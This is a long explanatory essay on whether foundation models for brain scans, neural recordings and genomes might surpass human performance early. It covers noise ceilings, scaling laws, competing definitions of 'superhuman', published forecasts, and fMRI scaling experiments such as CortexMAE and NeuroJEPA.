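# Could foundation models for brain scans, neural recordings and genomes surpass human performance early?

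## The data, the models and what counts as human performance

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best-known ones learn from text, but since about 2020 research groups have also built them for scientific measurements such as brain scans, recordings of brain activity, and the DNA of humans and other species. Unlike genomes, which nobody wrote and hardly anybody can read, the text that language models learn from was written by people, who can also judge the models' output by reading it.

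Some forecasters expect models of brain scans, neural recordings and genomes to surpass human ability early, perhaps before models surpass people at everyday work. The comparison is odd because human ability varies so much between kinds of data. A radiologist trains for years to read structural brain scans and reads them well. The same radiologist cannot read a raw functional scan, which consists of several minutes of changing values from a hundred thousand points. Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) call that task impossible in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*. Similarly, a geneticist can search a million letters of DNA for a known gene or a short pattern, but cannot tell by looking what the stretch does in a liver cell. Because people do so poorly at these tasks, a model could beat them and still perform badly.

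### Brain scans, recordings of activity, and DNA

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds a three-dimensional picture from small cubes called voxels. A structural scan is a single still picture of anatomy. At the usual resolution of about a millimetre, it holds several million voxels and shows strong contrast between tissues. Most of the difficulty comes from head movement and differences between scanners. Human vision is well suited to seeing a tumour, which appears as a shape with an edge, so radiologists set a demanding standard for tasks like this. They set a less demanding one for guessing a patient's age from the scan, since few of them ever practise it.

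Functional MRI (fMRI) takes a coarser picture, typically every second or two, and tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. In the standard format that Lane and colleagues use, the full volume has about 900,000 voxels, of which 132,000 lie in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. At one picture a second, the cortical voxels alone yield some 475 million numbers an hour. The signal is a fluctuation of only 1 to 2% in the image, and breathing and heartbeat also change the image. Many researchers therefore use parcellation, which averages the voxels within each of a few hundred regions before any modelling and cuts the data roughly a hundredfold. Averaging suppresses noise and saves computing time, but it discards any fine pattern in the voxels.

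Other instruments measure nerve cells more directly. Electrodes pick up the spikes of single neurons, each about a millisecond long, and microscopes can film cells that glow when they are active. A silicon probe follows hundreds of neurons at once and a microscope thousands or more, mostly in mice, whose brains have about 70 million. These recordings are fast but cover only a small fraction of the brain. They are also noisy, since the same neuron will seldom fire the same number of spikes when a mouse sees the same picture twice. Electrodes and magnetic sensors outside the skull also work in milliseconds. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes their data hard to combine with fMRI, whose time scale is seconds.

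DNA is closer to text, a string written in four letters, A, C, G and T. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports that one full set is 3,054,815,472 letters long and predicts 19,969 protein-coding genes. The number of genes is unsettled. *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set* puts it between 19,950 and 20,485, depending on the catalogue, and argues that all these counts are too high.

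The letters contain little noise. According to *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, one modern method reads about 20,000 letters at a stretch with over 99.9% accuracy, or fewer than about 20 errors per read. Another reads 100,000 to more than a million letters at a stretch with about 98% accuracy. Laboratories combine many overlapping reads, which cancels most of the errors. Measurements of what the letters do, such as how much RNA a cell makes from a gene, are noisier. They vary from one repeat to the next much as brain recordings do.

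Less than 2% of the genome codes for protein. The rest contains regulatory elements, which UMass Chan Medical School (2026) describes as switches that control when and where a gene is active. A team there has listed 2.37 million candidates in *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026), more than a hundred for every gene. A switch can sit hundreds of thousands of letters from the gene it controls, because DNA folds inside the cell and brings distant stretches into contact. Which switches are active also depends on the cell. Enhancers are switches that raise a gene's activity, and *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* (2026) covers more than 92 million links between enhancers and genes across 1,458 biological samples.

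A variant is a place where one genome differs from another. It can be a swapped letter, a few letters inserted or lost, or a larger rearrangement. Variant effect prediction means estimating what such a change does to a cell or a person. A harmful variant can lie in a switch far from the gene it controls, so a model that takes in only the gene cannot find it. This is why researchers care about context length, the number of letters a model can take in at once. *The DNA dialect*, a review of the field by Veiner and Supek, gives a range from a few hundred letters to a million, which is about one three-thousandth of the human genome.

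### How the models learn and how researchers test them

Unlabelled scans accumulate faster than scans with a reliable diagnosis, which require a clinic and an expert as well as a scanner. Developers can use the unlabelled data for self-supervised pretraining. They hide part of a recording, have the model predict it from the rest, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. In another version, they train the model to give similar outputs for two views of the same recording and different outputs for views of different recordings.

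CortexMAE, an fMRI model that Lane and colleagues built, illustrates the procedure well. They flatten the cortex into a two-dimensional map, so that sixteen seconds of scanning become a short video. They cut the video into patches, hide 90% of them, and train the network to predict the hidden patches, scoring it by the mean squared difference between predicted and actual values. They then discard the part of the network that makes the predictions and keep the part that turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use.

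Genomic language models are trained on DNA in almost the same way that other language models are trained on text. They learn to fill in masked letters or predict the next letter from the ones before it. Their training data doesn't mark where genes begin, but they may learn something about this if it helps predict the letters. Sequence-to-function models are trained on laboratory measurements as well as DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) presents one from Google, which takes in a million letters and predicts thousands of laboratory readings along them, such as gene activity and how accessible the DNA is. Veiner and Supek leave AlphaGenome out of their review of genomic language models because it was trained on such measurements. Comparisons between the two kinds of model have to allow for this difference in training data.

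Researchers commonly use a linear probe to find out what a pretrained model has learned. They freeze the model, feed it labelled examples, and train a simple classifier on its outputs. For a diagnosis, the probe looks for a weighted sum of those outputs that separates patients from healthy people, and researchers then test it on people whose data it wasn't trained on. The probe is too simple to learn much by itself, so a good score mostly reflects what the model learned in pretraining. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

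The source of the test cases also matters. A model can do well on new volunteers from a familiar project by relying on quirks of the project's scanner or recruitment. This reliance shows up when the model is tested on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from sources unlike those in training, such as another hospital, an older population or a different species. Yang and colleagues complain that results for most neuroscience models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come from a single site with little outside validation.

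### Scaling laws

To learn whether more data would help, researchers train the same model on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to the resulting errors. A common form is

L(D) = E + A·D^(−α)

where L is the model's error on test data, D is the amount of training data, and A is a constant that sets the scale. The form comes from work on text, notably *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which adds a similar term for the number of parameters.

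E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. For text, that paper identifies E with the entropy of natural language, because even the best reader can't fully predict the next word. The exponent α sets how fast the error approaches E as the data grows. With α = 0.3, ten times the data halves the error above E. With α = 0.1, it removes only about a fifth, and halving the error above E takes about a thousand times the data. A small difference in α can therefore determine whether collecting more scans is worthwhile.

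E needs careful interpretation because it is estimated from a curve fit, not measured directly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines it as a bound that no model can beat, yet reports a higher value for diffusion language models, which fill in text over several rounds, than for models that write from left to right. Part of the fitted E may therefore reflect the training method. Curves fitted to text also may not apply to other kinds of data. Yang and colleagues doubt that they apply to neuroscience, where data are scarce, people differ and signals drift.

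A scaling law also does not include a human performance level. Researchers could measure one for next-word prediction by asking people to guess the word, but nobody has a meaningful human score for filling in hidden patches of cortex. Falling error alone is therefore not enough to determine when a model has overtaken people.

### The noise ceiling

Noise limits how well any model can score. An encoding model, for example, predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or does. (A decoding model does the reverse.) When a person watches the same film clip twice, a voxel responds differently each time. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, list shifts in attention, breathing and measurement noise among the causes. A model given only the film clip makes the same prediction both times,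 so it cannot match both responses. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach under these conditions.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a voxel's response is a repeatable signal with variance σ_s² plus independent noise with variance σ_n². Two measurements share only the signal, so the correlation between them is

r = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²).

A model that predicts the signal exactly has a correlation of σ_s / √(σ_s² + σ_n²), or √r, with one noisy measurement. Psychologists have long used the same rule for tests, where the correlation between an observed score and the true score is the square root of the test's reliability (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026).

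If repeated measurements correlate at 0.36, no model can correlate above 0.6 with a single measurement, except by luck. A model that correlates at 0.45 reaches 0.45 / 0.6 = 75% of that ceiling. The same model explains 0.45² = 0.20 of the total variance, which is 56% of the 0.36 that can be explained. Both percentages are correct, but 75% makes the model look better.

It is easy to go wrong here. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns against treating the 0.36 as if it were the highest possible correlation, and its survey of the literature suggests that this is the most common reading. In the example the mistake would put the model at 125% of the ceiling. Another trap is the averaging of repeats. Noise partly cancels in an average, and with n repeats the ceiling rises to

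√(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²/n)),

a formula that Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, take as their starting point. For this voxel ten repeats give a ceiling of 0.92. The model's own correlation rises as well, to 0.69, so its share stays at 75%. The share goes wrong only if someone divides a score on single measurements by a ceiling for averages, or the reverse.

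The choice of unit affects how good a model looks. *TRIBE* (2025) describes an encoding model that predicts brain activity in people watching films. Each participant saw two of the films twice, which let the developers estimate a ceiling for the model's correlation, and its correlation averaged 0.54 of that ceiling. The paper calls this 54% of the explainable variance, but 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, so the share of variance is its square, around 30%.

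Ceilings are also estimates, and often low ones. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for four common estimators and checked them against simulated data and real recordings. When the repeats come from different people, whose brains express the same signal differently, the estimators treat part of that difference as noise, so the ceiling comes out too low and the model appears closer to perfect than it is. In such cases they suggest reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised one, which for the model above would be 0.45 to 0.75. The ceiling can also come out too high, because noise shared across repeats, such as slow scanner drift, is counted as signal. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) notes that random noise lifts some voxels above 100% of their ceiling.

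A well-designed model can still fall short of the ceiling because it has too little training data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues define the ceiling for a model with unlimited training data, which no fMRI laboratory has.

### Four standards for "superhuman"

A claim that a model is superhuman needs a human comparator, the person or group whose performance the model has to beat. For brain and DNA data the word can refer to any of four standards:

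- An unaided expert, who looks at the data with no tools beyond a screen.
- An expert with software, who can run the usual analyses, consult databases and then exercise judgement.
- The best conventional method, a program that needs no foundation model and perhaps no expert.
- The noise ceiling, which has nothing to do with people and limits every model and every expert alike.

When experts can't read the raw data, any model that does better than guessing beats an unaided expert. But on a structural scan, the unaided expert may well be the hardest practical standard to beat, harder than conventional programs. How the standards on the list rank in difficulty therefore depends on the type of data.

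Results from Lane and colleagues show that whether a model surpasses human performance can depend on the standard used. They tested how well three versions of CortexMAE could identify autism diagnoses from fMRI scans of 826 people, and average accuracies ranged from 60.4% to 62.0%. No radiologist took the test, but one with only the raw recordings would be guessing, which yields 50 to 55% depending on the scoring method, so the model beats an unaided expert. An expert with ordinary software, however, could compute the correlations between brain regions and train a simple classifier on them. This functional connectivity baseline, the conventional method in their benchmark, scored 59.8%, and they do not regard the foundation models as reliably better on diagnoses. Nobody estimated a noise ceiling for the task, but the model misclassified nearly four in ten people, so there is no sign that it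 has reached one.

So the same result, from a model that would be no use in a clinic, can be reported either as AI beating radiologists at detecting autism from fMRI or as AI barely improving on a table of correlations.

### Two meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean that models surpass people on brain scans or genomes before they match people at ordinary tasks such as writing a report or running an errand. Whether this happens depends as much on progress in the ordinary tasks as on progress in biology. It also depends heavily on what the models are compared with. They could surpass an unaided expert reading a raw fMRI recording as soon as they beat chance, but they might still not have surpassed the best conventional method years after language models have mastered office work.

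"Early" can also mean early in scale, with little data or computing power compared with what language models use. AlphaGenome looks like an example if its training set is counted in genomes, but the set is large if counted in measurements. Kosiorek, in *AlphaGenome*, a conference talk on the model, counts just two training examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. Together they contain more than five billion letters, and they are accompanied by thousands of laboratory readings, each of which required an experiment.

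A model might surpass human performance early in one sense of the word but not the other. It might need very little data but still succeed late, because no laboratory had collected even that much until recently. Or it might be the first to succeed, but only after a hospital network had pooled a million scans.

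## Arguments and forecasts about early superhuman performance

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tried to predict what large language models would be able to do in 2030. He thought that people underestimate progress because they take the current state of the art and add whatever improvement feels reasonable, so he preferred to measure the past rate of progress and extend it. Most of the post concerns speed, cost and skills such as mathematics, but a short passage on new kinds of training data explains why models might come to understand some natural data better than people do.

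### Steinhardt's argument

Steinhardt inferred that humans and language models would be good at different things, because human abilities were shaped by evolution and those of language models come from huge amounts of internet data. He expected models to be well ahead of people at mathematics, programming and hacking by the time they matched people at recognising what happens in a video. He saw no strong reason for progress to level off at the human level, especially in subjects like mathematics, for which evolution never specialised us.

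An older observation supports this step. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours recalls that the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the human visual cortex performs, and arrived at figures far beyond what computers of the 1970s and 1980s could do. Seeing feels easy because we never notice this work, and the brain does nothing comparable when a person looks at a page of DNA letters.

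Steinhardt expected developers to train their models on more than text and pictures, partly for commercial reasons. A chemist, for example, would pay for a model that could explain a protein in words and edit it on request. Developers were also running short of text, and he cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Two of the largest alternatives were astronomical data, which he expected to reach exabytes a day soon (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and genomic data, at around 0.1 exabytes a day. His list of unfamiliar data also included brain scans.

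A model trained on all this could form concepts that people don't have. He wrote that it might understand "stars and genes" much better than we do but still struggle with basic physical tasks. Data on those tasks are expensive to collect, and evolution has made people good at them, so human performance is hard to match. He put only a 40% chance on a general-purpose model of 2030 being able to assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari by itself. He gave no probability for the claim about stars and genes, which he worded cautiously ("might", "plausible").

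The evolutionary step explains why people are bad at reading genomes, but it does not show that a machine would be good at it. Evolution did not equip us to predict lottery numbers either, and no amount of training will produce a model that can. Expecting a machine to succeed requires a further reason. The two candidates are that the labels in these fields come from nature and that the human standard is low.

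### Labels that come from nature

A model trained on human labels learns to predict what the labeller would write. If radiologists overlook a certain kind of tumour, their labels will omit it. A model trained on instrument measurements, such as recorded gene activity, is not limited in this way and can use cues that no expert has ever noticed.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) divides all tasks into those that people can learn and those that nobody can, and lists some in the second group that narrow AI systems already perform. One is telling a person's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. The labels for that task are facts about the patient and don't depend on an eye doctor's reading of the photograph.

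But the argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because people supply many of the labels in brain and genome research. The autism diagnoses that Lane and colleagues tried to predict from fMRI were clinicians' judgements, so a model trained on them still learns from human judgement. Human labels also limit a model less than the argument assumes. When labellers make different mistakes, their errors partly cancel over thousands of examples, and a model can become more accurate than the typical labeller.

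A bigger problem for the argument is that computers can also provide labels without a human ceiling. A computer can check a program by running it, and can check the answers to many mathematical problems in a fraction of a second. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model that practised reasoning on checkable problems. By that estimate, training turned tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of new material. So by 2025 mathematics and coding already had the advantage that the argument claims for biology, and they didn't need a laboratory to get it. Natural labels are still just as good, but there is much less reason to expect superhuman performance in biology first.

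### A low human standard

The other argument for early superhuman performance is that human performance is a low standard, so models should pass it soon. Some definitions of "superhuman" make this almost automatic. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues on which a system is superhuman if it outperforms 100% of humans, with no minimum quality required. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is on the top level with the chess program Stockfish. Calculator software is at level 0, "No AI", although it beats everybody at arithmetic.

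A little arithmetic shows how much difference a low standard can make. To forecast a benchmark, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, and then fits an S-shaped curve over time. One such curve is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which models get halfway and k is the steepness. If people score h on the same scale, models overtake them at

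t* = t₀ + (1/k) · ln(h / (1 − h)).

If k is 1 per year, models overtake people about 2.9 years before the halfway date on a task where people score 0.05, and about 2.2 years after it on a task where people score 0.9. The lower human score alone accounts for this difference of about five years. Models could therefore surpass people at reading genomes before they surpass them at office work, even if they reached the halfway point on genomes several years later.

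The numbers in this example are invented, and the curve is least reliable near chance. Epoch AI warns that when models still score at chance, it is hard to predict how much more computing power they need before they start to improve. A low human baseline is still a very good reason to expect models to surpass humans early, but when the model in the example overtakes humans, it has covered only 5% of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

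### What critics can reply

A model can be very valuable even if the human standard it beats is low. One could accept that models may surpass people early and still object that this matters little, because people do these tasks so badly. This objection is strong against a model that does slightly better than guessing on raw fMRI, but much weaker against AlphaFold. Hardly anyone can work out a protein's shape from its sequence, so the human standard was low there too, but AlphaFold comes close to the accuracy of experiments for many well-studied proteins, and laboratories rely on it. Epoch AI quotes the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose team had struggled with one problem for years until it combined its own model with AlphaFold's predicted structure.

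Noise is a more complicated objection. The noise ceiling may be too low for any model to be useful, but a model can still surpass an expert who sees the same recording. The ceiling can only keep the margin small, which again affects how much the win matters. Noise could still prevent a win if the expert can also talk to the patient, because the recording's ceiling then no longer limits the expert. It could also delay one, because models learn less from each hour of noisy data. DNA letters are hard to predict for a different reason, their high entropy.

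Scarcity of data is a direct argument against the claim, or at least against the word "early". Useful data is scarce even for genomes, despite the volume of sequencing. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, one day of genomic data at Steinhardt's figure would be 25 to 250 times as large. But sequencing machines read the same stretch many times, and any two people's genomes differ in only about one letter in a thousand, so most of this output repeats data a model has already been trained on. The sequences also come without measurements of what they do.

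Brain recordings are scarce because every hour of data needs a volunteer and a scanner or a surgeon. Epoch AI quotes a US National Academies report that describes the life sciences as short of reliable, well-curated data for training models, except for nucleic acid sequences and structural data. The shortage includes brain recordings and many of the measurements that sequence-to-function models learn from. Data scarcity may therefore be the most serious objection to expecting early superhuman performance from brain models, though it is a weak objection for models trained only on DNA sequences.

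Finally, a prediction that nobody can check is hard to use. Suppose a model predicts that, in liver cells, one changed DNA letter will silence a gene half a million letters away. Only a laboratory test can confirm it. Steinhardt raises a version of this objection in his own post. He expected the models of 2030 to have most effect on work that needs no slow or costly experiments and whose results a computer can score (or that breaks down into reliable steps). Genomics often doesn't meet these conditions, although mathematics easily does. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a short companion to the longer report, similarly contrasts software developers, who can try something, see whether it roughly works and try again, with drug developers, who must wait for laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

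This objection is mainly about how important the predictions are, since an unchecked prediction can still be right. But it also affects the claim that models could surpass humans early, because nobody can show that a model is superhuman at a task without knowing the correct answers. Researchers therefore test models on existing measurements kept out of the training data. That works for a benchmark, but it is less help to a doctor whose patient has a variant that no laboratory has studied.

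### The forecast seen from late 2026

General-purpose models have moved fastest in mathematics and coding. When Steinhardt wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. In his August 2025 talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reported that models from two organisations had reached gold-medal level a few weeks earlier. He thought models would probably solve open mathematical problems within about six months.

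Since then, forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses predictions its writer made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for how long a software task models could complete already looked too conservative. Later, amid news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, the writer decided that the prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also failed, though on closer inspection that case was more ambiguous. Epoch AI had expected that models might solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier saturated.

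Steinhardt's ordering put mathematics and code early, and that part has held up very well. The part about physical tasks is harder to judge. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to the driverless cars in San Francisco when someone in his audience objected that progress was confined to the digital world.

Steinhardt never quite made the stronger claim that models would surpass people on brain scans and genomes before ordinary tasks. General-purpose models give that claim no support, since they write proofs and software but remain weak on brain scans. Extending the usual trend lines can't settle the question either, because those lines compare models with a human score, and raw fMRI has none. Sohl-Dickstein showed a chart of such trends, in which models took until 2015 to reach the human level on benchmarks from 1998, but only until 2023 on benchmarks from 2019.

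Steinhardt thought a shortage of text would push developers towards data from genomes and telescopes. Epoch AI agrees that public text may run out before 2030, but expects developers to make up the shortfall with images, video and audio, and with synthetic data produced by models. It does not include genomes or brain scans among the general-purpose sources it discusses, and treats biological data as training material for narrower models.

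In *Building an AI Polymath*, cosmologist Shirley Ho (2026) similarly describes most scientific foundation models as narrow, and as far from the leading language models in their data, size and training objectives. Her example from astronomy, foundation models that cover more than 200 million celestial objects observed in 39 different ways, fits Steinhardt's "stars" rather well. But these are specialist models, as are AlphaGenome and CortexMAE.

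This counts against Steinhardt's picture of a single model that talks, proves theorems and understands genes, but much less against the possibility that some foundation model overtakes people on genomes, since a specialist model would be enough. The distinction between general and specialist models may also fade. Epoch AI suggests that the best general assistants for biology might call on tools like AlphaFold, or receive extra training on biological molecules. If an assistant passes a question about DNA to a specialist model and reports the answer, whether the assistant "understands genes" depends largely on whether the specialist is counted as part of it.

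### Epoch AI's extrapolation for molecular biology

The most explicit forecast close to this subject is the molecular biology chapter of Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The report fits the S-shaped curve described above to the record scores on a benchmark and uses it to predict when models will approach a perfect score. It also gives a 90% prediction interval but warns that the true uncertainty is larger.

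The chapter applies this to three problems. On PoseBusters, which tests whether a model can predict how a small molecule sits on a protein, models are on course for a near-perfect score within a few years. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, they should reach a near-perfect score by 2030, with a wide margin of error. Predicting whether two arbitrary proteins will interact looks further off, because current methods produce too many false positives, and Epoch AI calls its curve for that problem highly uncertain.

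None of the three involves a genome or a brain. The chapter notes steady progress in predicting the effects of single-letter variants, measured on the public archive ClinVar, but includes no curve for it. It forecasts that predictions for DNA and RNA will improve much as those for proteins did, if researchers can find or generate enough data. The forecast depends mainly on that condition, since AlphaFold had a large existing database of experimentally determined structures to learn from, and Epoch AI regards it as an open question whether comparable data will be available for other problems.

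The chapter also warns about benchmarks. Scores on docking benchmarks such as PoseBusters have climbed, but models did barely better than chance in a separate "in the wild" test of whether small molecules bind to proteins.

The curves run from chance to perfect performance and include no human score, so they avoid the problem of easy wins over humans but can't show when a model becomes superhuman.

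### Ho's case for one model across the sciences

Ho's essay argues for building a single "polymathic" model that learns from telescopes, medical scanners, sensors and simulations as well as text, which is roughly the kind of model Steinhardt imagined. Ho is not a neutral observer, because she founded Polymathic AI, a non-profit collaboration that develops such models.

The design takes advantage of the fact that the many kinds of instruments produce only a few types of data. A developer could write one method for turning images and volumes into tokens, another for time series, and another for networks. The model would also receive a description of the instrument and how researchers used it, so that it could learn to clean and calibrate the data itself. An fMRI recording would fit this scheme fairly easily as a series of three-dimensional snapshots. To supply the data, Ho proposes a shared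 "Science Data Bank", which experts would curate at first and software would later expand.

The case for early superhuman performance depends on whether learning in one field helps in another. Ho describes a direct test that trains one model on field A and then on field B, trains a second on B alone with the same amount of computing, and compares the two on B. In fluid dynamics, mixed training has produced better results in small and some medium-sized trials. Training on biological fluids or ocean simulations made models better at aerodynamics and astrophysics.

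This would matter a great deal for brain recordings, because knowledge from other fields might help make up for scarce data. But the evidence comes from the most favourable case. Air, oceans and gas clouds obey the same conservation laws, which is one reason Ho would begin with such fields. Gene regulation and cortical activity share no known equations with airflow or with each other. Ho acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of how much knowledge passes between disciplines, and that current methods can't merge models with very different designs.

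Ho also partly answers the objection about unchecked predictions. In physics, researchers often know the law behind the data, so they can inspect a trained model to see whether it has found that law. For DNA or cortex, there is usually no such law to look for, and researchers still have to check a model by experiment.

### The missing forecast

No public forecast seems to give a date or probability for a brain or genome model surpassing people, and no forecasting question on the subject seems to exist. Steinhardt did give odds for mathematics. He put an even chance on the model he forecast for 2030 proving more of five randomly chosen theorems than the median member of a university mathematics faculty, and proving them faster. Ho writes of transforming discovery within a decade but sets no threshold for success.

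Such a forecasting question would not be hard to write. One example is whether, by 2030, a model will predict the measured effects of a thousand unpublished regulatory variants more accurately than a panel of geneticists using their usual software. Whether the panel can use that software would probably affect the answer more than the choice of date.

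## Scaling experiments on fMRI recordings

Forecasting the progress of brain models requires extrapolating from a measured rate of improvement, and for fMRI such measurements are recent. Lane and colleagues presented theirs in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and a larger study followed that September. In both studies, the models learn only from the recordings, without being given information about what the volunteers saw or heard.

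### Training CortexMAE

Lane and colleagues trained CortexMAE on 2,058 hours of recordings from 980 people in the Human Connectome Project. This American study scanned adults aged 22 to 35 while they rested, performed seven kinds of task or watched films. Standard software finds the folded sheet of cortex in each person's scan and aligns it with a shared template, so that a given point lies in roughly the same place in everyone. A few cuts then let the template lie flat, producing an image of 224 by 560 pixels, of which about 77,000 contain cortex.

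Before training, Lane and colleagues standardise the values twice. They first subtract each pixel's average over time and divide by its standard deviation, which removes constant differences between tissues that would otherwise obscure the signal. Then they do the same across the pixels of each picture. In a test of identifying which of 21 conditions a volunteer was in, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger, the model scored 99% when trained with these two steps and 16%, no better than guessing, when trained without them.

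The model receives clips of sixteen pictures, one per second. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels and four seconds, so a clip contains 1,456 patches, and hiding 90% of them leaves about 146. A hidden position stays hidden for the whole clip, because the model could otherwise fill the gap by copying the same spot from a few seconds earlier. The encoder, the part that Lane and colleagues keep after training, processes only the visible patches. The decoder fills in the rest from the encoder's output and a placeholder for every hidden patch. Training covers 320 million pictures, or about 43 passes through the collection, and takes 28 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

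The task is possible because activity in distant parts of the cortex rises and falls together. Lane and colleagues found a sign that the network had learned this: its internal code for position came to resemble a map of the default mode network, a set of regions most active at rest, although nothing in the training data marked those regions. But the network can also reduce its error more easily, by predicting the rim of a hidden patch from the visible patch beside it, because neighbouring points on the cortex behave so similarly. Lane and colleagues saw this happening, and eliminated it in a side experiment by excluding a four-pixel border around each visible patch from the score.

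### Regions, flat maps and voxels

Lane and colleagues trained two other versions with nearly the same network. One receives the averages of 400 cortical regions, so each picture is 400 numbers, and training takes 11 hours. The other receives the 132,000 cortical voxels directly and takes 50 hours to train. The flat map lies between them in input size and training time.

The extra time goes mainly to reading the recordings from disk. The computer can load 60,000 pictures a second as regional averages but only about 2,000 as voxels, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. Arithmetic adds little, since all three versions divide a picture into a similar number of patches (364 to 465) and need a similar number of operations.

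The flat map keeps patterns smaller than a region, which the regional averages lose, but it omits structures below the cortex. Lane and colleagues tested whether this omission mattered by adding deep structures to the regional version, which brought no improvement. Cortical voxels keep the most information, including some about anatomy, such as cortical thickness. That may be why the voxel version was best at estimating age, while the flat map was best at recognising what people were doing or looking at. Lane and colleagues conclude that an intermediate format works best for current amounts of data and computing power. The best format could easily be different with a hundred times the data.

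### Loss and the amount of data

Lane and colleagues trained the flat-map version on subsets of the collection, from 50 people (110 hours) up to 880 people (about 1,800 hours). They fitted a power law to the three smallest runs and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones. In this small test, the larger runs' loss on new volunteers from the same project matched the prediction.

The exponent of the law is −0.01, or α = 0.01 in the notation used earlier. If there is no floor under the loss, ten times the data changes it by a factor of

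L(10D) / L(D) = 10^(−α).

For α = 0.01, a tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by 0.977, a cut of about 2%. Lane and colleagues cite an exponent of −0.1 for language models, which gives a factor of 0.794, a cut of about 21%. Their own runs cover a sixteenfold range of data, over which the loss falls by less than 3% under the law. Halving the fMRI model's loss would require about 10³⁰ times the data, which is more than anyone will collect.

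The comparison is probably too harsh on fMRI. Squared error on brain activity and error in predicting words are different quantities, so 2% of one need not be worth less than 21% of the other. A bigger problem is the floor E, which both calculations ignore. If the loss is really E + A·D^(−α), a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes has a slope of about

−α · (L − E) / L,

which is smaller than α whenever part of the loss is irreducible. Suppose that unpredictable noise accounts for 90% of the loss. Then a true exponent of 0.1, as good as the one for language, would look like 0.01.

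fMRI is noisy enough to make this plausible. When Lane and colleagues averaged a hundred reconstructions of the same clip, each made with different patches hidden, the large patterns survived and the unstructured noise disappeared, because nothing in the visible patches predicts it. But nobody has measured E for this task, and a change of 3% is too small to estimate it from the curve. The exponent therefore shows that the total error falls very slowly. It leaves open how much of the learnable part remains.

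Lane and colleagues also tested the model on data from another source, the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight volunteers looked at thousands of photographs in a more powerful scanner. The loss on those recordings also fell as the training set grew, but more slowly than the power law predicted. Some of what the model learned from additional people was apparently specific to the Human Connectome Project.

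Lane and colleagues varied the network's depth from 3 to 15 layers, and performance stopped improving beyond 9 layers, or 37 million parameters in the encoder, on both datasets. They infer that a fairly small network is enough to model everything in this collection. Larger networks might still be useful with more data.

### Data against model size

Ye, Pan and colleagues tested that possibility in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), using data from more than 200 sources. They trained networks of about 2 million to 92 million parameters on six training sets of 2,585 to 63,401 recordings, each set contained in the next. The experiments took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. However, they reduced each recording to the averages of 100 cortical regions, a quarter as many as in the regional version of CortexMAE, so the study does not test scaling on voxels.

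Their model, NeuroJEPA, doesn't fill in missing values. It receives eight versions of the same segment of a recording, two of which contain most of the regions and time points and six of which contain much less. The network turns each version into an embedding, and training pulls all eight towards the average of the two fuller ones. A network could satisfy this demand trivially by giving every recording in the world the same embedding, so a second term in the loss pushes the embeddings of different recordings to spread out:

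L = 0.95 · L_align + 0.05 · L_spread.

L_align is the average squared distance from the shared target, and L_spread measures how far the embeddings depart from an even spread. A low L is of little interest in itself, so Ye and colleagues judged each network with linear probes on twelve tasks: estimating sex (in three datasets), age (in three), level of education, and five diagnoses.

More training generally helped, but networks trained with the same amount of compute could perform very differently. Additional data helped larger networks more than smaller ones, and this difference roughly doubled between the middle and the end of training. That fits the idea that the limit of 37 million parameters is specific to a dataset of 880 people rather than to fMRI in general.

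Ye and colleagues then asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on more data or on a larger network. They compared networks at equal compute and estimated how each option changed the score on each of the twelve tasks. The estimated effect was clearly higher for data on eight tasks, and the difference was unresolved on the other four.

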